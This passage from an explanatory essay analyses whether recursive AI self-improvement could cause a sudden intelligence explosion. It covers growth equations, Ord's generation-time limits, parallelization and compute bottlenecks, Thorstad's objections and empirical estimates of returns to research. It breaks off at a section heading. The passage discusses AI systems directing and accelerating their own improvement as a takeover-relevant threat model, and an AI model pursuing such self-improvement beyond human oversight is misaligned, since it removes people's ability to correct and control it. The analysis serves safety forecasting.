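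Byrnes guesses that an AI using this method could reach human level on roughly one gaming GPU, including all its training. He puts the compute required at a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2.5 × 10²¹, which is 1/400 of Cannell's lowest estimate. A gaming GPU that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need more than nine months, but a company with thousands of better chips might finish within hours if the method ran well in parallel.

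Byrnes also expects very little research between the first impressive version and one far beyond human ability, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. At the low end, the new AI would become superhuman almost as soon as somebody got it working, and at the high end, a team of 30 people would need about a year. *AI 2027*, a forecast of a takeoff based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

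This scenario doesn't require recursive self-improvement. People would find the method, and it would be good enough to make the AI superhuman. This isn't foom as defined here, because the AI's own improvements don't drive it. But it would be just as sudden, and several of the arguments against foom would no longer apply. For example, diminishing returns over many rounds of self-improvement wouldn't matter if one round were enough.

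Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then suddenly transform what people can do. He gives a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but not that the idea behind human intelligence is equally simple. Brain researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars looking for that idea.

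His case also depends on a prediction he does not defend, that language models will never reach superintelligence. If they do reach it, a brain-like method would arrive in a world that already had very capable AI, and would be much less likely to take everyone by surprise.

Cannell thinks today's neural networks already use the brain's main technique, while Byrnes thinks they lack it. Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, which favours Byrnes because it suggests that brains probably learn from text in a way that current systems don't. Cannell has a partial answer, since a child also learns from years of sight, sound and movement. Even if something important is missing, researchers might find it in pieces over ten years, each improving existing systems a little.

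## Models of the self-improvement loop

Historical comparisons don't settle how fast self-improvement would be. Economists and computer scientists have instead written equations for how each improvement affects the next. These equations leave out processors and wiring. Most also leave out how long each round of improvement takes, which matters a great deal for foom.

### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for how good an AI system is at improving AI. In the standard model, the speed of improvement depends on how much ability there already is:

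d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If *r* is 0, there is no feedback and ability grows in a straight line. If *r* is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential, as in Yudkowsky's example of the reinvested bond. If *r* is between 0 and 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times add up to a finite total.

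If *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so ability becomes infinite after two years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation may still describe a long stretch of growth well, until a factor it omits begins to dominate.

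The table shows how much *r* matters when the first doubling takes one year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20 years | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 6 months | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

A value of *r* above 1 therefore doesn't imply a rapid intelligence explosion. All these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so a thousandfold gain within a month at *r* = 1.2 would require a first doubling in about five days.

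### Jones's equation applied to AI

The equation doesn't explain where *r* comes from. Most recent work takes it from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, the speed of technological progress depends on the number of researchers, *L*, and on the level that technology has already reached, *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since people working at the same time often make the same discovery or get in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent *β*, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers improve it at only 71% of the earlier percentage rate.

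In this model, technology can't even grow exponentially if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones argued that growth had been steady in the past because better technology supported a growing population, which included more researchers.

AI could expand the research workforce much faster than births do. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *C* is the computing power available, the total amount of AI labour is *C* times *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives

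d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

This is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. *r* exceeds 1 when *λ* exceeds *β*, so that each gain in efficiency adds useful labour faster than it uses up easy ideas. With *λ* at 0.7, a *β* of 0.5 gives an *r* of 1.2, while a *β* of 0.9 gives 0.8. (Some papers use *r* for the ratio *λ*/*β* instead, which passes 1 at the same point.) Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on the values of *λ* and *β*, which have to be measured, and the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle it.

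*Why AI may not foom*, an essay on LessWrong, models an AI that ranks all possible improvements to its software by how much they achieve for the work they need, and makes the best ones first. The essay groups these improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the software's quality. An AI twice as good works twice as fast, so growth stays steady if each tier needs twice the work of the one before. Growth slows down if the work more than doubles, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

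The essay then estimated a doubling time of more than 50 years. It assumed that an AI as good as all the world's AI researchers together would arrive in 2080, after 80 years of research. In its first year, the AI would add one more year's worth of research, a gain of about 1.3%. But this calculation treats each year of research as adding the same amount of quality. If software quality had instead been doubling every year up to 2080, the same AI would at first also double it every year.

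These models mostly describe AI that needs less computation to run, rather than AI that becomes more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the difference. In its model, greater efficiency has the same effect as population growth in Jones's model, because the same chips can run more automated researchers. Greater capability raises the limit on what automated research can do but adds no researchers, and a fixed population of researchers can't sustain exponential growth. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on improving its intelligence.

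In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) added more feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

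A curve that takes six years could still produce foom, because most of its growth comes at the end. In the example with *r* = 2, ability takes nearly two years to rise a thousandfold, and all the remaining growth, up to infinity, happens in the last 17 hours. If human level lay near the end of the curve, the model would predict foom, but only by assuming that an AI could invent, test and install many generations of improvements in less than a day.

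### Why the rounds matter

The continuous equation assumes that every tiny gain starts producing further gains immediately, but real feedback has delays. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. People rarely notice steps that short, but a step in AI research can last for months.

Ord therefore treats self-improvement as a series of rounds. Each one adds something to ability and takes a certain time, which he calls the generation time. After any finite number of rounds, ability is still finite, however large the gains were. A singularity needs infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. In August 2026 he proved that one occurs if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

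- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity, meaning infinitely many rounds of self-improvement in a finite time, requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total. Rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to one year. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If rounds can't be shorter than some minimum length, a singularity is impossible.

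Ord shows with two extreme cases that the gains per round hardly matter for this result. A loop has no singularity if round *n* takes 1/*n* units of time, even when each round multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Shortening round *n* slightly, to 1/*n*^1.01 units, produces a singularity even when the round adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

These cases also show that whether a loop has a singularity is a poor guide to its speed. Starting from 1, the loop without a singularity reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in its first three rounds, and a number with more than 600 digits in its fourth. Those four rounds take about two units of time, in which the loop with a singularity gains about two points.

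Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Continuous models allow this only in a narrow range of cases, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, which might arise if each of *A* researchers became slightly more productive as their number grew. When growth comes in rounds, such growth is the normal result. If every round takes three months and adds *A*² to *A*, an ability of 2 becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, and about 3.3 million at the end of the first year.

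### A loop with a shortest round

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, published a model in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Human engineers had been doubling computer speed every few years. If AI running on those computers did the engineering instead, each doubling would halve the time to the next. With a first round of two years, the rounds take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, for a total of four years. Yudkowsky's example of chips that double in speed every 18 months has the same form.

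The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the singularity can come without speed doubling each generation, as long as machines in the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first. If the first round takes two years, the singularity comes after about 3.3 years, but it never comes if the machines are only *n* times as fast.

Both models assume that faster thinking shortens every part of each round. Ord objects that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and money, and that new generations of chips take time to produce, especially if they need a new method. Suppose, then, that ability doubles every round, and that rounds shrink as Solomonoff described until they reach a minimum of a quarter of a year.

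| Time | Ability, no shortest round | Ability, shortest round 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Year 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| Year 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| Year 5 | – | 512 |
| Year 6 | – | 8,192 |

A minimum round length removes the singularity, but ability still grows 16-fold every year once rounds reach that minimum. It reaches a thousand times its starting level after five and a quarter years. Whether a minimum rules out a rapid intelligence explosion depends on how long it is. If each round took a day, ten doublings would take ten days.

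Ord thinks the most plausible course has four phases. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually AI's ability would level off, perhaps well below any ultimate limit on intelligence, for example because some areas lack training data.

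### What sets the shortest round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short. Some improvements to AI take decades, such as developing a successor to the process that prints today's finest chip patterns. Finding a better way to run a model's main training takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same.

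With current methods, training time is the most likely lower limit on the length of the most important rounds of self-improvement. A run the size of the largest in 2024 would take about a week even with as many chips as could share the work efficiently. In practice, developers have let such runs last for months. Emberson and Edelman (2025), cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), predicted that the largest runs would stop getting longer by around 2027.

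Even if training runs stop getting longer, they won't necessarily get shorter. A developer who finds a method twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but can't get both benefits in full. An AI directing its own improvement would face the same choice, and if it shortened every run as much as possible, it would give up some of the gain from each round. The best length might still be much less than three months, because a shorter run lets the next one start sooner.

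Experiments add to the minimum generation time because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one. People also spend time checking a new model before they use it, although they could choose to skip this. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would replace some of the guesswork.

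### Whether a neural network can rewrite itself

Rounds could be much shorter if an AI could improve itself without training a new model. In Yudkowsky's early writing, a "seed AI" would read its own source code, find flaws and fix them. That might take minutes, and the improved program could start on the next flaw at once.

Deep learning makes it much harder for an AI to edit itself. A neural network's abilities come mostly from billions or trillions of parameters that nobody wrote and nobody can read like a program. An essay on LessWrong argued that this should make people much less confident in a rapid intelligence explosion, because an AI would have to train an expensive successor instead of editing itself.

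Some readers replied that the parameters are more like compiled code, which is generated from source code. They counted the training program, the network's design and the choice of data as the source code, all of which an AI can rewrite. This is true, but a rewritten training program has no effect on the model until somebody runs it.

Another reader suggested that AI might learn to predict what happens when it edits parameters directly, as it has learned to predict how proteins fold. The essay's author doubted that an AI could work out which parameters to change without roughly the same computation as training. It would also need feedback about whether the change had worked. Neither side had a proof, and an AI might find a few valuable edits this way. But the suggestion doesn't explain how an AI could keep finding them for many rounds.

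An AI can improve itself more quickly than by training a new model. It can write itself better tools, train its existing parameters a little further, or make its arithmetic use the chips more efficiently. According to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), developers can improve AI significantly without expensive retraining. Such changes might give an AI a sudden boost, and it might make several in a day or two. They would sustain a rapid intelligence explosion only if the AI kept finding more, and there are good reasons to expect that it would run out and find no more until someone trained a new model.

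This obstacle comes from deep learning. A system written as modular code that the AI itself could understand might avoid it on the same chips.

### Dividing research among many AIs

Jones's equation accounts for duplicated effort by assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, less than two, however many there already are. The equation therefore sets no limit on how fast a large enough workforce could make progress.

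Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers cannot speed up R&D without limit. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first.

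Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model. This means whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. The effect on an explosion depends on how quickly those means improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result is unchanged.
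- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, there is an explosion, but it is slower.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

A rough translation into Jones's terms assumes that the largest useful workforce grows as *A*^*p*. When the workforce is at this limit, *r* becomes 1 + *pλ* − *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, *r* keeps its original value of 1.2 if *p* is 1. If *p* is 0.8, *r* falls to 1.06, and a thousandfold gain takes 8.4 years instead of 5.8, assuming the first doubling still takes a year. If *p* is about 0.71, *r* is 1 and the acceleration disappears.

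A company can't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it has. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single binary digit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, which is too many even to store. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Each training run also contains steps that must happen in order, which extra chips can't shorten.

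Coordination may be less of a problem for AIs than for people. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of education, so Trammell expects a large improvement when AIs take over the work. But that improvement would happen only once, while the workforce might keep growing. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually make teams of AIs more diverse than human teams.

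Trammell's argument fits the LessWrong comment better than most because he accepts that computing can run massively in parallel and places the limit in the research itself. He doesn't claim that this limit will necessarily delay an explosion, and he says hardly anyone has studied how large it is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

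Besides adding researchers, AI might speed up research by getting better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill known as research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compared this skill in AI systems and human experts and put the rate of improvement into an existing forecasting model. With this change, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. This result assumes that the recent trend continues throughout the forecast. Better taste would avoid many wasted experiments, but it would not shorten a necessary training run.

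### Whether insight is serial

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) makes a stronger claim about research than Trammell does. He models a person directing AI agents through a task. The agents can handle routine decisions, but the person has to make any decision that is new to the agents. If a fixed share of decisions is new, a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

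The model excludes AI that pursues its own goals without human direction, so its limits don't directly apply to a fully automated loop. Liang extends it to self-improvement by treating the human effort as the AI's own. He accepts that AI can automate and divide the routine parts of the work, such as tuning settings and running experiments, but argues that new insights must come one after another, because each depends on understanding the last. If 10% of scientific work consisted of such insights, adding agents could speed up the work at most tenfold under Amdahl's law.

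Liang assumes that insight is serial rather than deriving it from the model. Some discoveries clearly depend on earlier ones, but researchers can pursue several ideas at once, and they often don't know in advance which will work. A thousand AIs that each tried a different idea might find the next good one much sooner than one AI that tried them in turn. They would still have to wait for that discovery before building on it, so Liang's assumption is probably true of part of research.

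Even if insights had to come one after another, they could still come quickly. Liang acknowledges that a fast-thinking AI could get through a long chain of insights in a short time, so takeoff could be fast in calendar time but seem slow to the AI. The argument limits what a company can achieve by running more copies, but it counts against a rapid intelligence explosion only if the steps between insights also take a long time. Experiments and training runs might cause that delay, which Liang's model doesn't include.

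### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI might come close to human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs correspondingly strong evidence.

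His comparison with population growth shows that a model can fit the past well and still fail to predict the future. A well-known 1960 model of the world's accelerating population growth predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad argues that AI research will slow down, as drug research has, because good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems being studied.

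This is a persuasive reason to expect diminishing returns, but Jones's equation already includes them. An explosion requires only that *β* be smaller than *λ*. In one of Thorstad's own examples, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips doubled in density about 21 times in that time, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research effort than the one before. If AI researchers ran on those chips, and their number doubled with each doubling in density, they would more than meet the rising need for research. The example doesn't account for how fast factories could build the chips, but it shows that a large total decline in research productivity can be compatible with accelerating growth.

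Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, another use of Amdahl's law, is a stronger objection to foom. If an AI could speed up all but a tenth of its work, it would improve at most ten times faster. Mature kinds of software can also improve slowly. According to *Why AI may not foom*, about 30 years of compiler research made typical programs only three to eight times faster. A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, as Ord points out, because AI would then make a decade's progress in a year, though not in a week.

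He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The evidence from chess and Go is weak, because it depends on measuring performance by ratings instead of odds of winning. The efficiency model also avoids part of this objection, since it measures how much human-level research the chips can do.

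Thorstad is more convincing about philosophers' arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he cited Alan Turing, whom he considered only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet who helped create the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Turing's skill at design may also have been far above average, and many equally intelligent people didn't share it.

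Bostrom supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under constant research effort, which would mean that improvement got easier in proportion to capacity. An AI that added its own growing effort would then improve at a rate proportional to the square of its ability, which is the growth equation with *r* = 2. In Bostrom's example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that research effort was not constant, as the 18-fold increase shows, and that doubling a computer's capacity doesn't double its intelligence. Without constant effort, Bostrom's reason for setting *r* at 2 no longer holds.

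Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad's complaint that proponents generalise from short periods. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth would be accelerating, but if the pattern continued there would be no singularity. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period cannot establish that it has one. Such measurements cannot rule out an explosion either, because weak returns now could be followed by strong ones later.

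The choice of measure can also mislead people. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between mistakes would become infinite, but its reliability would only have risen to 100%. Ord makes this point about the "time horizon", which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses to measure the length of tasks an AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on that kind of task, not unlimited intelligence.

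Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis reply that Thorstad argues against too strong a version of it. They argue that a weaker claim, that AI will greatly speed up progress for a while after it starts contributing to research, would be nearly as worrying if true. This reply keeps the concern about safety but gives up the part of the hypothesis that foom requires. To defend foom, they would need evidence that the gains stay large over many rounds of self-improvement and that each round takes only days.

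## Estimates from the record of AI research

In Jones's model, software progress on a fixed stock of chips can accelerate only if each gain adds more research labour than the next gain requires. Economists have tried to test this condition using what human researchers have achieved so far.

### Measuring the return to research

The central quantity is the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done on it doubles. It equals *λ*/*β* in Jones's equation, so it passes 1 at the same point as *r*. Efficiency usually means how little computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, OpenAI found that the computing needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

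Suppose that total research in some field grew eightfold (three doublings) while its software became 16 times more efficient (four doublings). The return is then 4/3 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, and each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.7 times as much research as the one before. If AI did the research, each doubling of efficiency would double the workforce, so the next doubling would take 84% as long as the last. With a return of 0.7, each doubling would need 2.7 times as much research as the last and take 35% longer.

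When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assumed that the efficiency of training language models and research effort had both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1, exactly on the dividing line.

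### Estimates from different fields

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collected estimates of the return for several kinds of software. Most came from Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
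| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, where the range was 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that the return for language models was at least as high.

The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, though most programmers don't work on inventing better algorithms. Close to half of the types of algorithm also hardly improved, so the median falls near the boundary between those that stagnated and those that improved quickly. If slightly more had stagnated, the estimate would have been close to zero.

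Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They thought that improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, might double the return. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which would not be available in a software intelligence explosion.

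Their final range therefore includes both an explosion and a process that fizzles out. Even a return above 1 would have to fall eventually as software approached its physical limits, although those limits may be very far away. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives 65% for improving chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone, but both of those routes depend on factories, which makes them too slow for foom.

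Later work has reached similar results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimated a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It also estimated a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, for growth in the share of research tasks AI can do, using METR's time horizons and data on how long such tasks take people. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, which they did in 49% of simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

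Davidson and colleagues simulated several feedback loops, and their simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not overturn this result if AI took over new tasks fast enough, which agrees with the high estimate for capability. But the result also relies on feedback loops outside software, so it does not show that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

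These estimates draw on much of the same data about algorithmic progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 49% figure also does not account for any shortage of computing power for experiments.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The estimate of 1 from Cunningham and colleagues uses a rate of progress that other researchers dispute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to pretrain a language model to a given standard had fallen each year to a third of the previous year's level. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. An estimate from December 2025 put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Ho (2026) put it at a factor of 10 a year for the whole process of building a model. The table shows what several rates imply if research effort tripled every year.

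| Annual gain in efficiency | Implied return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 6 times | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, while higher estimates often include later stages of training. According to Forethought, a single improvement at those stages can raise performance in a particular field as much as using more than five times the training compute. Estimates for models trained since 2024 are also less certain, because outsiders have little data on the compute used to train them.

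The efficiency of running a model can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training it. The cost of running language models of equal ability halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, a tenfold fall each year. This fall reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better software. Eth and Davidson estimated that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, a fourfold gain each year.

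The highest estimates are for developers matching earlier results, a rate that MIRI's Technical Governance Team put at 16 to 60 times a year. A developer who repeats an old result already knows that it is possible and roughly which methods work, and may be able to train on answers from a better model. An AI at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so these rates probably overstate how fast it could improve itself.

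The choice of rate can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also asked how much each improvement in AI must raise research productivity for progress to accelerate by itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At a return of 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

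To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. They assumed that the benefit was roughly zero in February 2025, and the index had risen by 16 points since then. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They also thought the engineers had very likely overestimated the benefit.

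But if algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. With sixfold progress, the threshold would roughly equal the estimate. The estimate is also an average over a period in which AI became increasingly useful to researchers, so the latest figure could be higher.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly found that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. In its simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

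### Whether researchers can replace chips

AI researchers usually test an idea by training models with it and without it, which takes computing power. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much computing per researcher when *σ* is 2, but 1.4 times as much when *σ* is 0.5.

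The next table shows how much useful research effort rises when the number of researchers grows and the number of chips doesn't. It assumes that researchers and chips start out equally important.

| *σ* | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | No limit |

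When *σ* is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. If *σ* is 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting level when chips have a weight of 50% in the calculation, and ten times the starting level when they have a weight of 10%. A bottleneck of this kind could therefore allow a large burst of progress before stopping the acceleration.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. The usual condition on the return to research applies if *σ* is above 1, but if it is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. If they did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

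They then estimated *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in this period, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. This suggests that researchers can substitute for chips quite easily.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the relevant input was experiments near the size of the largest current models. These models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimate in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

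Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts included staff who did no research, and many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and similar sources.

The data on computing for research were even weaker. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, which implied that the company spent a third as much on research computing as on training. They applied it to every company and every year. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI had used only about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments.

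The method depends on changes over time, so an error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The second version therefore assumes a fixed number of experiments while trying to measure how companies traded researchers against experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged that this estimate "could be badly wrong". In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still described the findings as inconclusive.

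### Ways around the bottleneck

Eth and Davidson thought that a fixed supply of chips would slow software progress but might not stop it from accelerating. They argued that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If software improved enough for a laptop to train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale.

This helps only if experiments on models of a fixed size remain useful. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, companies use better algorithms to build more capable models, and experiments have to become more advanced to remain useful. That uses up the savings from better algorithms, so the number of experiments stays the same.

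Eth and Davidson's argument about small experiments is more promising. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. Human researchers already do this, so the practice wouldn't by itself remove the bottleneck. AIs doing research would have to become better at it than people are, and keep improving.

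A large AI workforce might also waste fewer experiments. It could check code for errors before a run, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. These savings are plausible but limited. If half of all experiments were useless, avoiding them would double the number of useful experiments the same chips could run, but that gain could be made only once.

Eth and Davidson also suggested that research might move towards scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning, which need less computing, or even towards systems that people or AIs design explicitly instead of training. The first change could happen quickly, but the gains may soon run out, as with an AI that rewrites its own scaffold. The second would require a kind of AI that nobody has yet made competitive.

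### Progress that depended on larger machines

A fixed supply of chips could also limit progress by reducing the benefit of new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Some algorithms therefore bring their full benefit only to developers with enough computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose ability equals the amount of computing used in training, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms, *A*. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. A historian who saw *A* and *T* rise together would measure rapid algorithmic progress and might wrongly expect it to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

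Eth and Davidson raised a similar concern. Each time computing power grew, researchers could look for newly practical methods, and they may have found the easiest ones first. On fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, where the easy discoveries might soon run out.

The pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found has another explanation. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well on larger machines and little reason to perfect methods for smaller ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would look for different improvements, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement might still be possible this way. The historical record doesn't show how well this would work, because leading companies have never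 had to try it for long.

### What human research can show

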